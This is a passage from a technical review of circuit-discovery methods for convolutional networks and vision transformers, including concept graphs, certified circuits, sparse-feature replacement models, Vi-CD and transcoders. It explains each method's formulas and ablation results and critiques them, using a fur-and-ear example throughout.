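The researchers made smaller graphs, with four layers each, to compare standard ResNet-50 and VGG-16 networks with two kinds of variant. One kind had learned from the repainted ImageNet pictures, which make texture uninformative. The other had learned without labels through SimCLR, a method that varies the colours of its training images. Both kinds had fewer low-level concepts than the standard networks and combined them less. Kowal and colleagues suggest that these variants rely less on texture and colour, so they need fewer concepts to represent them.

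If so, two networks with the same architecture could build the concept of an ear in different ways, as the experiments with repainted images already suggested. But the evidence is indirect, because the researchers counted clusters and links without measuring how many of the missing concepts were textures. Their averages include toy poodles and Newfoundlands, two breeds with hanging ears, but their published graphs show other classes.

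### From active units towards the output

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, look for several small circuits in the network's response to a single photograph, whereas the graph for a jay or a tow truck covers a whole class. They start with every unit whose response to the photograph is among the strongest 1% of that unit's responses across the dataset, and follow each one forwards to the next layer. A link from a source unit s to a target unit t must pass two tests.

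For the first, they set the source to zero and measure how far the target's response falls:

effect(s → t) = max(0, a(t) − a(t with s at 0))

sensitivity(s → t) = effect(s → t) / total effect of s on the next layer

For the second, they compare the images that most strongly activate the two units:

overlap(s → t) = number of top images shared by s and t / number of top images of s

The sensitivity must be unusually high, as judged by a statistical method for identifying extreme values, and the overlap must reach the average for all units in the target's layer. Each target that passes both tests becomes a source, and the process continues until no links pass.

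Because of the division in the first test, the sensitivity describes where a unit's influence goes, not how much a target depends on that unit. If a fur unit raises an ear unit and 49 other units by 2 each, its sensitivity for the ear unit is only 0.02. The ear unit therefore doesn't stand out, even though its response might drop to 0 without the fur unit.

In a ResNet-50, one circuit for a photograph of a peacock runs from a unit for blue tones, through units for blue scales and textured blue surfaces, to one for blue patterns on decorative objects. A photograph of a scoreboard produced 17 circuits, including ones for sky, flags and a clock. Some photographs of different classes share circuits, such as one for a radiating pattern in both a daisy and a peacock.

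### Removing the circuits

To test the circuits, Kwon and colleagues removed all the units in them and measured the network's output scores for 100 photographs. They compared this with removing the same number of units from outside the circuits, or at random. The table gives the average scores:

| Network | Nothing removed | Circuits removed | Units outside circuits removed | Random units removed |
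| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 16.12 | 15.66 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 14.58 | 13.80 |
| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.93 | 19.03 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.88 | 15.01 |

The circuits clearly contain important units. But each circuit starts from units that respond unusually strongly to the photograph, and removing those would probably do more damage than removing random units, even if the circuit's links were wrong. Removing equally active units from outside the circuits would be a fairer comparison. Kwon and colleagues call the circuits faithful because removing them lowers the scores. Testing faithfulness in the stricter sense would require removing everything outside the circuits instead.

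They tested the links more directly in the last block of ResNet-50. Removing links in order of sensitivity steadily reduced performance, and adding them back in that order restored it. The method of Rajaram and colleagues produced slightly steeper performance curves, so it ranked the most important links first somewhat more reliably. But Kwon and colleagues report a larger total drop with their own method.

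In a study with 33 people, participants rated the circuits' relevance to the photograph at 3.65 out of 5, and 70% thought the method captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than the Visual Concept Connectome. More than 90% found the connections appropriate. These answers show that the circuits look sensible, as expected, because the overlap rule selects units whose images resemble each other.

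In another example, ResNet-50 mistook a schipperke, a small black dog, for a soccer ball. The researchers set each circuit to zero in turn, and separately doubled its activity. The score for the correct breed rose when they silenced a circuit whose images resembled soccer balls, and also when they amplified one related to schipperkes. Changing the circuits and measuring the result gives better evidence about the cause of a mistake than the resemblance between concepts alone.

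### What the overlap rule does to an ear

Suppose that 10 of a fur unit's top 100 images are also among an ear unit's top 100, an overlap of 0.1. The method compares this with the fur unit's average overlap with the units in the ear unit's layer. Say that layer has 500 units. If 100 of them are fur or dog detectors that each share 60 images with the fur unit, and nearly all the rest share none, the average is 0.12. The method then rejects the link between the fur and ear units, even if the ear unit can't respond without fur. If only 50 units share 60 images each, the average is 0.06 and the method keeps the link.

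We should expect only a small overlap between the images that most strongly activate a unit and those that most strongly activate one of its genuine building blocks. A fur unit's top images may show the shaggy sides of bears and sheepdogs, while an ear unit's may include smooth-haired hounds. The more a later unit adds to its inputs, the less its top images resemble theirs.

Curve detectors would do even worse. Many of the top images for unit 379 in mixed3b show clocks, so it would share hardly any with an ear unit, however much it contributed to the ear's outline. The rule could therefore accept fur and reject curves, making it look as if ears are built from fur. The rule favours paths like the peacock circuit, in which every unit responds to something blue.

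The first formula has a separate problem, because it turns every negative effect into zero. In the first invented example, a fur unit excites a later unit and a pointed-tip unit inhibits it, and the later unit's response to a spaniel's ear is 1.25. Setting the fur unit to zero removes the whole response, so its effect is 1.25. Setting the pointed-tip unit to zero raises the response to 2, so its effect is negative and the formula records it as 0. The circuit would therefore include the fur unit but leave out the pointed-tip unit, which stops the later unit from responding to a German shepherd's ear.

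*EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) also loses information about inhibition, but in a different way. It first finds a small part of a photograph that is enough for the network to give the same answer, such as about 5% of the pixels for a mountain dog in ResNet-18. It then scores links between units by the absolute size of the weights times the source's activity, so an inhibitory link can get a high score but looks the same as an excitatory one.

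### Whether the circuit survives different photographs

All these methods rely on a particular set of images, and different photographs of the same thing might give a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the units whose inclusion doesn't depend much on which images are used. The technique works with any discovery method. The paper's image tests used simple methods, rather than those above, that score each unit on photographs of a class and keep the highest-scoring fraction in every layer.

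They run the chosen method 1,000 times, each time deleting each photograph with a probability of 60%, so about 20 of 50 photographs remain. They include a unit in the certified circuit if the method selects it in more than 95% of runs, and exclude it if the method selects it in fewer than 5%. They class units in between as undecided and leave them out too.

With deletion probability p and a required share of votes τ, the number of changes to the set of photographs that the guarantee covers is

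r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The formula comes from counting votes. Replacing one photograph doesn't affect 60% of runs, because they delete it anyway. In the worst case, a unit loses its vote in the other 40%, so one that started with 95% of the votes would keep a majority of at least 55%. With two replacements, only 36% of runs are certain to be unaffected, and the unit could fall to 31%. The standard settings for images therefore guarantee stability against only one added, removed or replaced photograph, with 99.9% confidence.

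Anani and colleagues say that the certified decision stays the same after such a change, but the count guarantees only that the unit keeps a majority of votes. A second analysis that again required 95% could leave the unit undecided. Covering five changes would require deleting about 89% of the photographs in each run, leaving five or six out of 50. The researchers report much larger guarantees when they start with more images.

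### Results and a problem with the accuracy measure

The researchers found circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-101. They then set every unit outside a circuit to zero and measured how often the network still recognised photographs of the circuit's class. Size is the fraction of units that the circuit keeps. The other four datasets contain unusual, difficult or corrupted images:

| Test images | Whole network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Size of ordinary circuit | Size of certified circuit |
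| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% | 98% | 0.70 | 0.42 |

For each kind of circuit, the table gives the size at which accuracy was highest. Certified circuits were smaller and more accurate than ordinary ones in every row. When the researchers repeated the search on the shifted images, certified circuits generally shared more units with the originals than ordinary ones did. ImageNet-O was an exception, with large differences between classes.

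The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because the test for a crocodile circuit uses only photographs of crocodiles. A network that labelled every photograph "crocodile" would be 100% accurate on this test. Suppose the whole network mislabels a photograph of a crocodile because its scores are 5 for "crocodile" and 6 for "alligator". If the circuit omits the units that detect alligators, the scores might become 4 and 1, which would make the label correct. The same circuit might well label a photograph of an alligator "crocodile" too.

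This would explain how a circuit can score 94% on images where the whole network scores only 7%. Testing each circuit on other classes would show whether it detects crocodiles or mostly suppresses the alternatives. The certified circuits are also too large to read as a diagram, since a third of a layer with 2,048 units is nearly 700 units.

The examples of removed units are encouraging. In the crocodile circuit, certification kept units for teeth and dropped one for birds. In the digital watch circuit, it kept units for watch faces and dials but dropped units for hands and wrists, which often appear with watches. The smaller watch circuit was also more accurate.

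However, a stable unit isn't necessarily relevant. If almost every photograph of a Labrador contains grass, a grass unit could be selected in nearly every run. Likewise, if all the photographs show long-haired dogs, a fur unit would probably survive certification even if it had no effect on the floppy-ear unit.

The analysis can also make the opposite mistake and leave out a unit that matters. Suppose half the photographs show spaniels and half show smooth-haired hounds. A fur unit might pass the scoring threshold only in runs that happen to keep more spaniels, so it would end up undecided and be dropped from the circuit, even though it could be essential for detecting a spaniel's ear. Running the analysis separately for each kind of ear would show whether the fur unit was unreliable or just specific to furry ears.

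## Vision transformers: tracing sparse features through attention

In a convolutional network, the connection from a fur unit to an ear unit has a fixed weight for each relative position. A vision transformer has no such grid of weights. It cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, each with its own token (a list of numbers). A 224 × 224 pixel image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. An ear 75 pixels long spans about five of them, so the network has to combine information from several patches to detect it.

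For each patch, an attention head in a vision transformer compares the tokens and calculates a set of weights that add up to 1 over the whole image. It then uses these weights to average information from all the patches, and adds the result to that patch's token. Suppose a patch at the tip of an ear draws on three patches with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the fur signals there are 2, 2 and 0. The head passes on 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8. In another photograph the weights might be 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and the same fur signals would give only 0.4. The network's trained parameters are the same for both photographs, but the strength of the connection between two patches depends on what is in the picture.

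After attention, a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token separately. Neither block replaces the token. Each adds its output to what is already there:

new token = old token + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, and every later layer can read it. A fur signal from layer 2 can therefore reach layer 9 without passing through an ear feature.

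Attention also removes one reason for textures to come before parts. In InceptionV1, an early unit can't detect an ear larger than its receptive field. A transformer's first attention layer can combine information from the whole image, so if its features still progress from textures to parts, there must be another cause.

### Sparse features at every layer

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, which they call ViT. Their autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. They accepted an autoencoder only if it left less than 15% of the variation unexplained.

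To check that the features were worth using, the researchers rated 640 features and raw units per layer without knowing which were which. Sixteen students with no background in the field did the same. Both groups found the features easier to interpret than the raw units in every layer. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with features such as the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene.

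The researchers then labelled 200 features per layer by hand, 6,600 in all. Colours and lines were common in early layers, and objects and their parts in later ones. Layer 5 of ViT, for example, has a feature for the foreheads of various animals. The order resembles InceptionV1's, even though the range of the transformer's attention doesn't require it. This supports the other explanation given earlier, that a detector for a part has to come after the simpler responses it combines.

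The early features, however, depend on how the image is divided into patches. One ViT feature detects an L-shaped corner only when the corner lies entirely within one patch. Moving a photograph by 8 pixels could therefore change which early features an ear activates, so anyone testing an ear feature should try the ear in several positions.

The second layer of ViT contains curve features. Kim and colleagues tested them with drawn curves, as the Circuits researchers had done, and found that each feature responded to a particular angle and that together the features covered the full circle. These curves each fit in one patch, whereas InceptionV1's best-known curve detectors respond to much larger ones. Kim and colleagues plotted the highest response to any curve at each angle, so the plots show what can activate a feature but not how reliably it responds.

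Other features respond to a fixed place in the image, such as a row, a column or a single patch, whatever the picture shows. Transformers can have such features because they add position information to the tokens. Position features help build more useful features in later layers, including a ViT feature for the left side of an object. An ear feature could use position too, but being near the top of the picture is a poor substitute for being behind the snout, since the dog may be anywhere in the picture.

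### Linking the features

The residual replacement model is a network of these features, with links between neighbouring layers. It also has a node in each layer for whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. The strength of the link from an earlier feature u to a later feature d is

I(u → d) = ∂m/∂d × ∂d/∂u × (u − u′)

Here u′ is u's median activation across the dataset, and m is the score for the chosen class minus the average score for all classes. The formula estimates how much m would change if u were set to u′ and affected m only through d.

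For example, suppose a fur feature has a value of 3, which is 2 above its median of 1. The ear feature rises by 0.5 for each unit of the fur feature, and the Labrador score rises by 0.4 for each unit of the ear feature. The link's strength is 0.4 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.4. If the ear feature had no effect on the Labrador score, the link's strength would be 0, however strongly fur excited the ear feature.

To trace an ear feature, m can be that feature's own activation. Kim and colleagues did this with a layer 3 feature in ViT for the upper half of a curve. The trace ran from colour contrasts in layer 0 to a line feature in layer 1, then to a simpler curve feature in layer 2, and then to the target, which also took input from line features. The Circuits researchers found a similar sequence in InceptionV1, though nobody has rebuilt the transformer's version by hand.

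The program finds a circuit by working backwards from the last layer, where it picks the k features that matter most to the target. In each earlier layer, down to the first, it picks the k features with the largest total link strength to those already chosen. Counting only links to chosen features can change which features it picks. In the invented table used earlier for Rajaram's algorithm, if only the ear unit is already in the circuit and there is room for two inputs, this search picks curves and fur, while a ranking by total contribution would pick fur and grass.

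Like Rajaram's algorithm, the search takes the highest totals, so it will usually leave out features that inhibit the target.

### A circuit for a tabby cat

Kim and colleagues describe a circuit that leads ViT to label a photograph "tabby":

| Layer | Features they name |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Fur texture |
| 2 | Fur texture, whiskers |
| 3 to 5 | Whiskers |
| 8 | Whiskers, a cat's eye |
| 9 | A cat's face, stripes, animal fur |
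| 10 | Tabby cat |

According to the paper, the face in layer 9 comes mainly from the whiskers and the eye in layer 8. The stripes and animal fur, also in layer 9, then contribute to the tabby feature in layer 10. So fur appears near both ends of the circuit, first as a texture and later as a more general clue that the animal is furry, but it joins the face only at the end. This fits poorly with a simple sequence in which texture becomes a part and the part becomes an animal.

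This diagram covers only one photograph, though, and such diagrams keep about three features per layer, so fur could contribute moderately to the face and still be left out. The whisker features might also respond to fine hair, since whiskers and fine hair both look like thin parallel lines.

A circuit for a hare in DINOv2 similarly starts with fur texture and with the eye, which the early layers treat as a texture or simple shape. By layers 4 and 5 the network has two features for an animal's eye, which also appear in its circuit for a goose. Later features cover the areas around the eye and the snout, and the last layer has features for the hare's face and for whiskers. The description of the circuit doesn't include ears, although a hare's ears are prominent.

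Some links in these diagrams show a feature persisting from one layer to the next rather than the network building a new one. The residual stream is a running sum, so a fur feature in layer 5 will often have a near-copy in layer 6, with a strong link between them. Kim and colleagues checked this in ViT's circuit for a Granny Smith apple by comparing feature directions. For each feature in the circuit, the most similar feature in the next layer was also in the circuit, and for most pairs of layers the strongest links joined similar features.

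One case looks more like construction. Two layer-3 features have cosines of 0.44 and 0.48 with a layer-4 feature, and their combination has a cosine of 0.62. But a different layer-3 feature reaches 0.68 on its own, so the evidence that the network combines the two is fairly weak. In a trace from fur to an ear, a long chain of strong links might contain only one or two steps where the concept changes, and those are the steps to test.

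### Measuring how much a circuit explains

To score a circuit, Kim and colleagues set every feature outside it to its typical value and calculated

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

If the score is 10 for the full network, 9 for the circuit and 2 for the empty circuit, the faithfulness is (9 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 87.5%. Faithfulness measures whether the circuit is enough to produce the score.

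To measure completeness, the researchers remove the circuit and apply the same formula to the rest of the network. If the score falls to 3, completeness is 1/8, or 12.5%. A low value means that the rest of the network works poorly without the circuit, so they subtract the value from 100% to make higher numbers better.

Both measures depend only on the final score, so the researchers added a third, which they call causality. They reset the circuit's features in one layer to their typical values and measured how far the circuit's features in later layers fell. If an ear feature drops from 4 to 2 and a snout feature from 2 to 1.5, the falls are 50% and 25%, which average 37.5%.

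The table gives the results for 1,500 ImageNet photographs, with one column for each kind of circuit:

| Measure and network | Random features | Raw units | Sparse features | Sparse features, Rajaram's method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness, ViT | 30.2% | 61.4% | 94.1% | 56.3% |
| Faithfulness, DINOv2 | 27.5% | 42.8% | 85.1% | 41.3% |
| Faithfulness, CLIP | 27.0% | 32.4% | 82.3% | 36.7% |
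| 100% − completeness, ViT | 78.1% | 94.2% | 99.6% | 92.5% |
| 100% − completeness, DINOv2 | 90.1% | 94.4% | 99.8% | 93.8% |
| 100% − completeness, CLIP | 84.4% | 95.4% | 99.7% | 93.5% |
| Causality, ViT | 35.6% | n/a | 54.5% | 57.2% |
| Causality, DINOv2 | 33.9% | n/a | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| Causality, CLIP | 31.1% | n/a | 53.8% | 55.1% |

Circuits of sparse features are far more faithful than circuits of raw units. The completeness scores are less informative, because random circuits already score around 80 or 90%.

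The faithfulness scores also don't measure how faithful the small circuits in the diagrams are. The researchers tested eleven circuit sizes, from no features to all of them, and summarized the results as the area under a curve. Feature numbers in layer 8 of ViT go up to at least 3,063, so three features are at most a thousandth of that layer. The paper doesn't give a separate score for the tabby circuit, which could be much less faithful than 94.1%.

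Part of the improvement came from better gradients rather than the features. Attention and normalization make gradients noisy in transformers, so the researchers used a method that removes or rescales some of the paths gradients travel along. In ViT, this raised the faithfulness of raw-unit circuits from 26.3% to 61.4%, and of feature circuits from 74.2% to 94.1%. A circuit can therefore score badly because of errors in estimating which units matter, even if the units are easy to interpret.

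For tracing an ear, causality is the most relevant measure because it's the only one that tests whether earlier features affect later ones. The scores are modest, at around 54% compared with 31 to 36% for random circuits. The reimplementation of Rajaram's method did as well or slightly better on causality, although it was much less faithful to the class score. Kim and colleagues attribute its causality result to its focus on how each layer affects the next. Choosing features for their effect on a label is evidently not the best way to find out how the network builds intermediate features.

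The researchers also tested some individual features. In a circuit for "freight car", they found a graffiti feature alongside ones for containers and wheels, and they chose a similarly irrelevant feature in six other classes, such as a bird feeder for "hummingbird". Removing these features hardly changed ViT's overall accuracy, from 84.9% to 84.8%, but the network became better at telling real examples of a class from pictures that contained only the misleading clue. Its average score on this test rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 would be perfect. This is direct evidence that the features affected the labels. The researchers don't report the equally simple experiment of removing an animal-fur feature and measuring the effect on an ear feature.

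### Pruning the connections between components

Kim and colleagues' links include the effects of attention but don't show which heads produced them. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, instead treat attention heads and MLPs as the nodes of the circuit. Each connection passes one component's output through the residual stream to a later component. By their rules, a network with 12 layers of 12 heads has about 2,000 connections.

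Their method, called Vi-CD, compares each photograph with a copy from which software has removed the object and filled in the background. To test a connection, the researchers replace what it carries with the signal from the copy. The input to a component v becomes

input(v) = Σ [iᵤ × rᵤ(original) + (1 − iᵤ) × rᵤ(copy)]

where rᵤ is the output of an earlier component u, and iᵤ is 1 if the circuit keeps the connection and 0 if it doesn't. If replacing a connection barely changes the score for the class, the program removes it for good and tests the next one. Connections that carry only information about a lawn make no difference, because the lawn is in both pictures.

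The researchers used 128 correctly classified photographs for each class. On a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections (at most about 200) kept nearly all the accuracy on the target class. The comparison methods use gradients to estimate the effect of each replacement instead of carrying it out. The best of them, EAP-IG, which averages gradients between the two pictures, needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy. A simpler version, EAP, did little better than random pruning on this network.

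An invented example may help explain why pruning one connection at a time can do so much better. Suppose a component computes min(1, fur + outline), and both inputs are 1. A small change to either input has no effect, so both gradients are 0 and a simple gradient method would rate both inputs as useless. Averaging the gradient as the inputs rise from 0 gives each of them 0.5, so EAP-IG would tend to keep both. Vi-CD might remove fur first, which leaves the output unchanged. Removing the outline as well would then change the output, so Vi-CD would keep that one connection and still produce the correct output.

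But if it had tested the outline first, it would have kept fur. Either circuit is faithful, but neither shows that the network normally has both kinds of evidence. A small faithful circuit can therefore be misleading about whether ears depend on fur or on outlines.

The researchers' repeated runs suggest that real circuits do contain alternatives like these. Circuits for the same class, found from different samples of photographs, typically shared 60 to 80% of the connections that appeared in either one. About a third of the connections (34.5%) appeared in at least 90% of runs. Żukowska and colleagues think the differences reflect redundancy in the network, although they also mention random variation in the search. Larger samples gave more consistent circuits. The connections from attention heads were the least stable, which is unfortunate because they carry information between patches.

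Circuits for related classes overlapped more than circuits for unrelated ones. In CLIP, the circuits for the two corgi breeds shared far more connections with each other than either did with the circuit for a revolver. This is consistent with the network reusing some of its processing of ears, snouts and fur. But a single attention head can carry many features, so a connection between two components doesn't show whether it carried information about fur, an outline or something else.

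As in the tests of certified circuits, accuracy was measured only on photographs of the target class. Two further results suggest that the circuits do more than favor one label. The union of two class circuits could distinguish the two classes without further training. The researchers also found circuits for text that misleads CLIP and suppressed the text's effect along those connections. Attacks using large misleading words then succeeded in 2.8% of cases instead of 39.1%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Applying the same treatment to other connections either failed to reduce the attacks similarly or badly damaged accuracy.

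Researchers could adapt the method to ears by changing the copies. If the software removed only a dog's ears, the circuit would contain the connections that carry information about ears. If it replaced a furry ear with a smooth one of the same shape, most of the connections left in the circuit would carry information about the fur.

### Transcoders and icons for abstract concepts

A sparse autoencoder describes the contents of a layer but not the calculation that produced them. A transcoder is a sparse substitute for the calculation itself. It takes the same input x as an MLP and learns to produce the same output:

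features = TopK(W₁x + b₁)

output = W₂ × features + b₂

TopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained one transcoder for each of CLIP's 12 layers, each with 49,152 features, and did the same for DINOv2. When they replaced all of CLIP's MLPs with transcoders, its accuracy on their test images fell only from 74.3% to 72.9%.

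The researchers wanted to know how a network recognises a concept such as "angry", which has no fixed appearance. They collected about 270,000 icons for 1,355 such concepts. An icon for "angry" might show a pinkish face and fire, and they suspected that the network uses concrete things like these as stand-ins for the emotion.

Their link from a source feature s to a target feature t is again activation times gradient:

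A(s → t) = aₛ × ∂aₜ/∂aₛ

Every transcoder feature responds to one fixed direction in the residual stream and adds another to it. If normalization only rescales, and TopK keeps the target t, the gradient is the dot product of the direction that s adds and the direction that t responds to. If a fur feature adds (0.6, 0.8) and an ear feature responds to (1, 0.5), for example, the dot product is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. When the fur feature's activation is 2, the link is 2 × 1 = 2. The dot product is the same for every image, so it serves as a weight does in a convolutional network.

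This simple form covers only the direct route through the residual stream, where both features are at the same patch. Fur in one patch can affect an ear feature in another only if attention carries the information between them, and the strength of that connection changes with the image. The CLIP network in this study uses patches 32 pixels wide, so a 75-pixel ear would spread over two or three of them in each direction.

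Ding and colleagues started from the score for a concept and followed only positive links backwards. They gave the concept a value of 1, divided that value among the concept's inputs in proportion to their links, and repeated this for each input. If an ear feature gets +2 from fur, +3 from an outline and −4 from a pointed tip, fur receives 0.4, the outline 0.6 and the tip nothing. The ear feature then appears to depend only on fur and an outline, although the tip had the strongest effect.

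### Whether colours lead to objects and objects to anger

To name the features, the researchers had a language model list what was visible in the icons and classify each item as perceptual (such as a colour, shape or texture), an object, an abstract idea or text. They labelled each feature with the items that best matched its activity and were present in the given icon. For a sample of 319 items on which at least two of three people agreed on a type, the model's classification matched theirs 84.6% of the time.

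Labeling features by co-occurrence would be risky in images of dogs. Fur and ears almost always appear together in photographs of spaniels, so a fur feature could easily get the label "ear".

Colours, shapes and textures had the largest share in every layer, while the shares of objects, abstract ideas and text grew gradually with depth. This trend is gentler than the one in the researchers' summary, where colours and shapes dominate the early layers and objects come before abstract concepts. Some paths went from a colour through an object to the concept, but in a large fraction of paths perceptual features dominated throughout. Fur could likewise contribute to the label "spaniel" both directly and by helping to detect an ear, and the order of the layers wouldn't show how much it contributed by each route.

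To test the circuits, the researchers added random noise to features on the paths with the largest contributions. Fairly strong noise in features that accounted for half of the circuit's contributions reduced the probability of the correct concept to about a seventh of its original value. Noise in the same number of features outside the circuit had almost no effect. However, as in Kwon's test, the control features weren't matched to the circuit's features for activity, and about 95% of transcoder features are inactive on any given image.

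In another test, the researchers kept the circuit and disrupted everything else with noise. The score was close to its value with no circuit and no better than with a random circuit of the same size, so the circuit failed the strict standard of faithfulness. When they also restored the most active 4% of the features outside the circuit, the score returned to 98% of its original value. With a random circuit instead, the score never recovered, even after they restored all the other features.

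The researchers reasonably conclude that the circuit is necessary, but the addition it needs may not be as small as they suggest. CLIP's transcoders have 589,824 features, and an average circuit has 162. If the 4% is a share of all the features outside the circuit, it is about 23,600 features, or roughly four-fifths of those active on a typical image. The diagram would then include features the network needs but leave out most of the others it needs.

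### Where the fur is

Kim's and Ding's circuits both average over patches. With 196 patches, each pair of features has 196 × 196 = 38,416 pairs of patches, far too many to draw. Kim and colleagues point out that neighbouring patches often carry similar information, and summing over them makes the calculation about 200 times faster. This probably loses little for a Granny Smith apple, whose colour and roundness are clear from the whole picture.

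For an ear, it removes the evidence that would separate an ear detector from a fur detector. The table shows what fur in different places might add to two invented features:

| Source of the contribution | Feature A | Feature B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fur on the ear | 2 | 5 |
| Fur just beyond the ear's edge | 0 | −3 |
| Total link from fur | 2 | 2 |

Feature A responds to fur on the ear regardless of what lies beyond it, while feature B responds to fur that ends at an edge, so B is sensitive to the ear's shape. Their links from fur are identical and don't show this difference. Vi-CD doesn't recover it either, because it keeps or cuts a connection for all patches at once. In InceptionV1, someone could tell the two features apart by looking at the grid of weights.

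The loss can be avoided, at least for a single feature. Before the final sum, Kim and colleagues' formula has a separate term for each patch that the earlier feature comes from. A researcher could choose an ear feature at one patch as the target and keep those terms. This would map where fur raises or lowers the ear feature's activation in a given photograph. The researcher could then test the map by resetting the fur feature first inside the ear and then just outside it.
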